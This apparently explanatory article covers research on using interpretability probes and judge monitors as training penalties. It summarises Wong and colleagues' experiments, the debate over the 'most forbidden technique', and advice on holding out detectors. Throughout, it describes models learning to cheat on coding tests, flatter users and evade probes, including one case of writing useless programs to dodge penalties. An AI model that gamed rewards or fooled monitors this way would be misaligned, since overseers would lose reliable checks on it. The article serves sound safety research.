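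### Dropping answers or penalising them

Dropping flagged answers teaches the model less about the probe than penalising them does. Wong and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. The table shows this comparison, without a rescaling step, for four invented answers to a mistaken patient. A positive number means training makes the answer more likely.

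| Answer | Reward | No monitor | Penalty of 1.0 | Flagged answer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Agrees with the patient, flagged | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | – |
| Agrees with the patient, not flagged | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong in some other way | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The penalty creates a large difference between the sycophantic answer the probe flagged and the otherwise identical one it missed. It also makes the missed answer more likely than it would be without a monitor. Dropping the flagged answer doesn't create this difference.

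In the coding runs, the probe's readings did not deteriorate when the researchers dropped flagged answers. But some of these runs still ended in cheating, because dropping an answer only removes an opportunity to reward cheating and doesn't discourage it. Even when the researchers used the correct labels to drop every program that cheated, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. Programs that tried to cheat but failed, or that included a cheat alongside a correct solution, didn't count as cheating, so they stayed in the training data and some earned rewards. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for dropping answers, so that the monitor also removes most of these borderline cases. Dropping flagged answers did not help when the monitor was a judge.

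Dropping answers also makes false alarms less harmful. In the medical task, the low threshold removed almost half of the good answers, but performance barely fell.

The strength of a penalty involves a similar trade-off. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the average of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio were less likely to end in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's readings on the trained model fell further (−0.24). Small or rare penalties didn't prevent cheating. At the other extreme, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up avoiding the penalty by writing useless programs, such as one that only printed a greeting, so these runs would look successful if judged only by the cheating rate.

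### Probes fitted on earlier failures

To fit the most effective probe in the coding task, Wong and colleagues let models learn to cheat in three unmonitored runs, then collected the models' programs on a separate set of problems and labelled them automatically. When they repeated the same three runs with a penalty based on this probe, none of the models learned to cheat and the probe's readings did not deteriorate. In seven runs with new seeds, the penalty also suppressed cheating, but the readings fell about as much as with the original probe. The readings therefore held up only when the runs that had supplied the probe's examples were repeated, and few developers could afford to do a large training run twice.

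The researchers fitted similar probes for the other two tasks but didn't use them in training. The table gives AUROCs on answers from each task.

| Task | Probe fitted on related examples from elsewhere | Probe fitted on failures from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical chat | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biography | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The last biography figure comes from only 93 answers, but the pattern is the same in all three tasks. For medical sycophancy, the probe fitted on instructed examples was not much better than guessing. The successful medical intervention also relied on labelled failures, because the researchers used answers from models that had already learned to be sycophantic to choose its threshold. They suggest that a developer could instead set the threshold from the share of answers flagged in the first 15 to 20 steps, when most answers should still be good.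 This would be harder for sycophancy than for coding, because the model was sometimes sycophantic before training.

So a probe that has to withstand training again needs examples of failures that have already been caught. These were easy to get in the experiments because the researchers had built the loopholes, and a program or judge model could label every answer. A developer who can label answers this way usually knows what the loophole is and may do better to close it. Faults in the reward that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. A probe for a general property such as sycophancy might still help with them, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to work well without examples from the task.

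### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some researchers think that developers shouldn't train on such signals at all. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called doing so "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers need interpretability tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving. If they also reward the model for passing a tool's checks, training will favour any behaviour that passes, including misbehaviour the tool can't detect, and developers will no longer be able to rely on the tool when they most need it.

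*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts this argument for language models but not for every possible AI system. Byrnes's counterexample is human compassion. On his account, the brain's reward system responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, but the reward doesn't directly change that belief, because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. A language model has no such separation, so the same training signal can change both the behaviour and the activations that a probe reads. Byrnes later added that even a brain-like system could learn to repeat deceptive behaviour that had happened not to trigger the probe.

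The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a plan to guide training with interpretability tools. Goodfire concedes that naively training a model through a probe teaches it to fool the probe. It proposes to avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning that developers should select from what the data already teach rather than push against it. For example, text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang teaches a model both arithmetic and slang. Goodfire wants to identify which parts of the resulting update belong to each and keep only the arithmetic. Blocking the direction for pirate slang doesn't work, because the model learns to produce the slang another way. Goodfire also points to its work on hallucinations, in which the probe still worked after training.

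In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), an online discussion of the plan, one critic argues that choosing among the parts of an update helps only if developers can interpret all of them. Otherwise, training pressure shifts to the parts they don't understand. The internal causes of flattery might not be as easy to recognise as pirate slang.

Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer can use slower, more thorough tools for a single test before release. Goodfire acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical. Many current tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a change in the model that makes one tool fail could make others fail too.

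Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Wong's co-authors, argued for studying the question in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (Nanda, 2026). All training rewards an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify with activations, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than knowing it is being watched. He also doubts the critics have much to lose yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

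One critic who replied to Nanda was mainly concerned that if a method appears to stop reward hacking, companies will probably use it until somebody shows that it hides the problem, even if they have no independent detector to check for hidden reward hacking. Nanda thinks researchers could find such damage fairly easily and should look for it now. He also expects the inconvenience of changing large training systems to keep companies from adopting these methods soon, though another commenter thought the changes would take a few days.

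Nanda was particularly worried about refitting a probe regularly during training. He thought that a developer who trained against a fixed probe could probably fit a new one afterward that worked, but that regular refitting would push the model to stop representing the property in any way a probe could read.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found the opposite in its setting. The researchers adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the probes' scores, which is a stronger pressure than a reward. In experiments on harmful answers, models soon got perfect scores from fixed probes while still helping with harmful requests. Training against probes refitted after every update reduced this behaviour. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B and probes fitted on instructed lies from Liars' Bench. The model's honesty score on 100 MASK prompts rose from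 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. For example, when asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model objected that it had existed. Refitting needed no new labels, because the researchers reused the original text and only recomputed its activations.

After this training, a newly fitted linear probe separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This is good evidence that refitting doesn't have to destroy a model's readable signals. But the main test of the new probes used the same kind of instructed lies as the training, so it doesn't show much about how well they detect the lies that the trained model still told under pressure. The researchers also picked the version of the model with the best MASK score, which somewhat inflates the measured gain in honesty. The improvement on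 harmful requests often came from garbled text, because a probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that probes refitted after training regained high accuracy, and that the training method determined whether the original probe kept working. Its results varied a lot during training, and it recommends repeating the runs. Nanda also asked how much harder it is to break a probe when the model learns only from a reward. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward penalties were enough to break the probe.

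The critics are therefore right that a probe can become unreliable when a developer trains against it, even if the model's behaviour improves. But the results so far don't fit the stronger claim that such training ruins every later attempt to read the model. They come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models trained for longer may differ. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) similarly accepts some uses of activations in training but warns against training on measures that resemble those used in evaluation.

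### Checks during and after training

When a probe raises few alarms after training, either the model has improved or the probe has stopped working. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the model never learned to cheat, and its programs showed no sign of a problem. But the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the programs at the start, and the penalties for these false alarms gradually changed the model until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe then caught only 48% of saved examples of cheating, down from 89%. If the model had begun to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half the cases.

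A developer should therefore save labelled good and bad answers before training and run the probe on them at intervals. Comparing the probe's scores on the same text in the original and current models can give an earlier warning and needs no labels. The scores may change a little for harmless reasons, but a steady fall means the alarm threshold is no longer reliable.

The behaviour needs a separate test from the probe. For sycophancy, this can consist of questions with known answers, where the user suggests the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Together, the results of the two tests narrow down what the training has changed.

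| Catch rate on saved failures | Sycophancy on questions with known answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Lower | Training worked and the probe is still usable |
| Unchanged | Not lower | The probe misses the kind of sycophancy that the reward encourages, or the penalty is too weak |
| Lower | Lower | Behaviour improved, but the developer needs a new probe |
| Lower | Not lower | Training has damaged the probe without fixing the behaviour |

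If the catch rate has fallen, fitting a new probe to the trained model shows whether the information is still there. This requires labelled answers, preferably written by the trained model, but a model that now seldom flatters will produce few flattering ones. The developer can instruct it to flatter, but instructed examples made poor training data for the medical probe.

The developer should also keep at least one detector out of training. A second probe of the same kind may not be different enough from the first. When training reduced one judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in that training fell by 30 to 34%. Probes may be less prone to this. In the coding task, readings did not fall for probes at layers far from the monitored one, even though all the probes were trained on the same examples. A safer choice is a detector that differs in both its training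 examples and its layer, or a different type of tool, such as one that describes activations in words.

A held-out detector also loses its independence if the developer keeps changing the settings and retraining until it stops flagging the model, because the developer has then used the detector to select the model. The final test needs a different detector that played no part in that selection.
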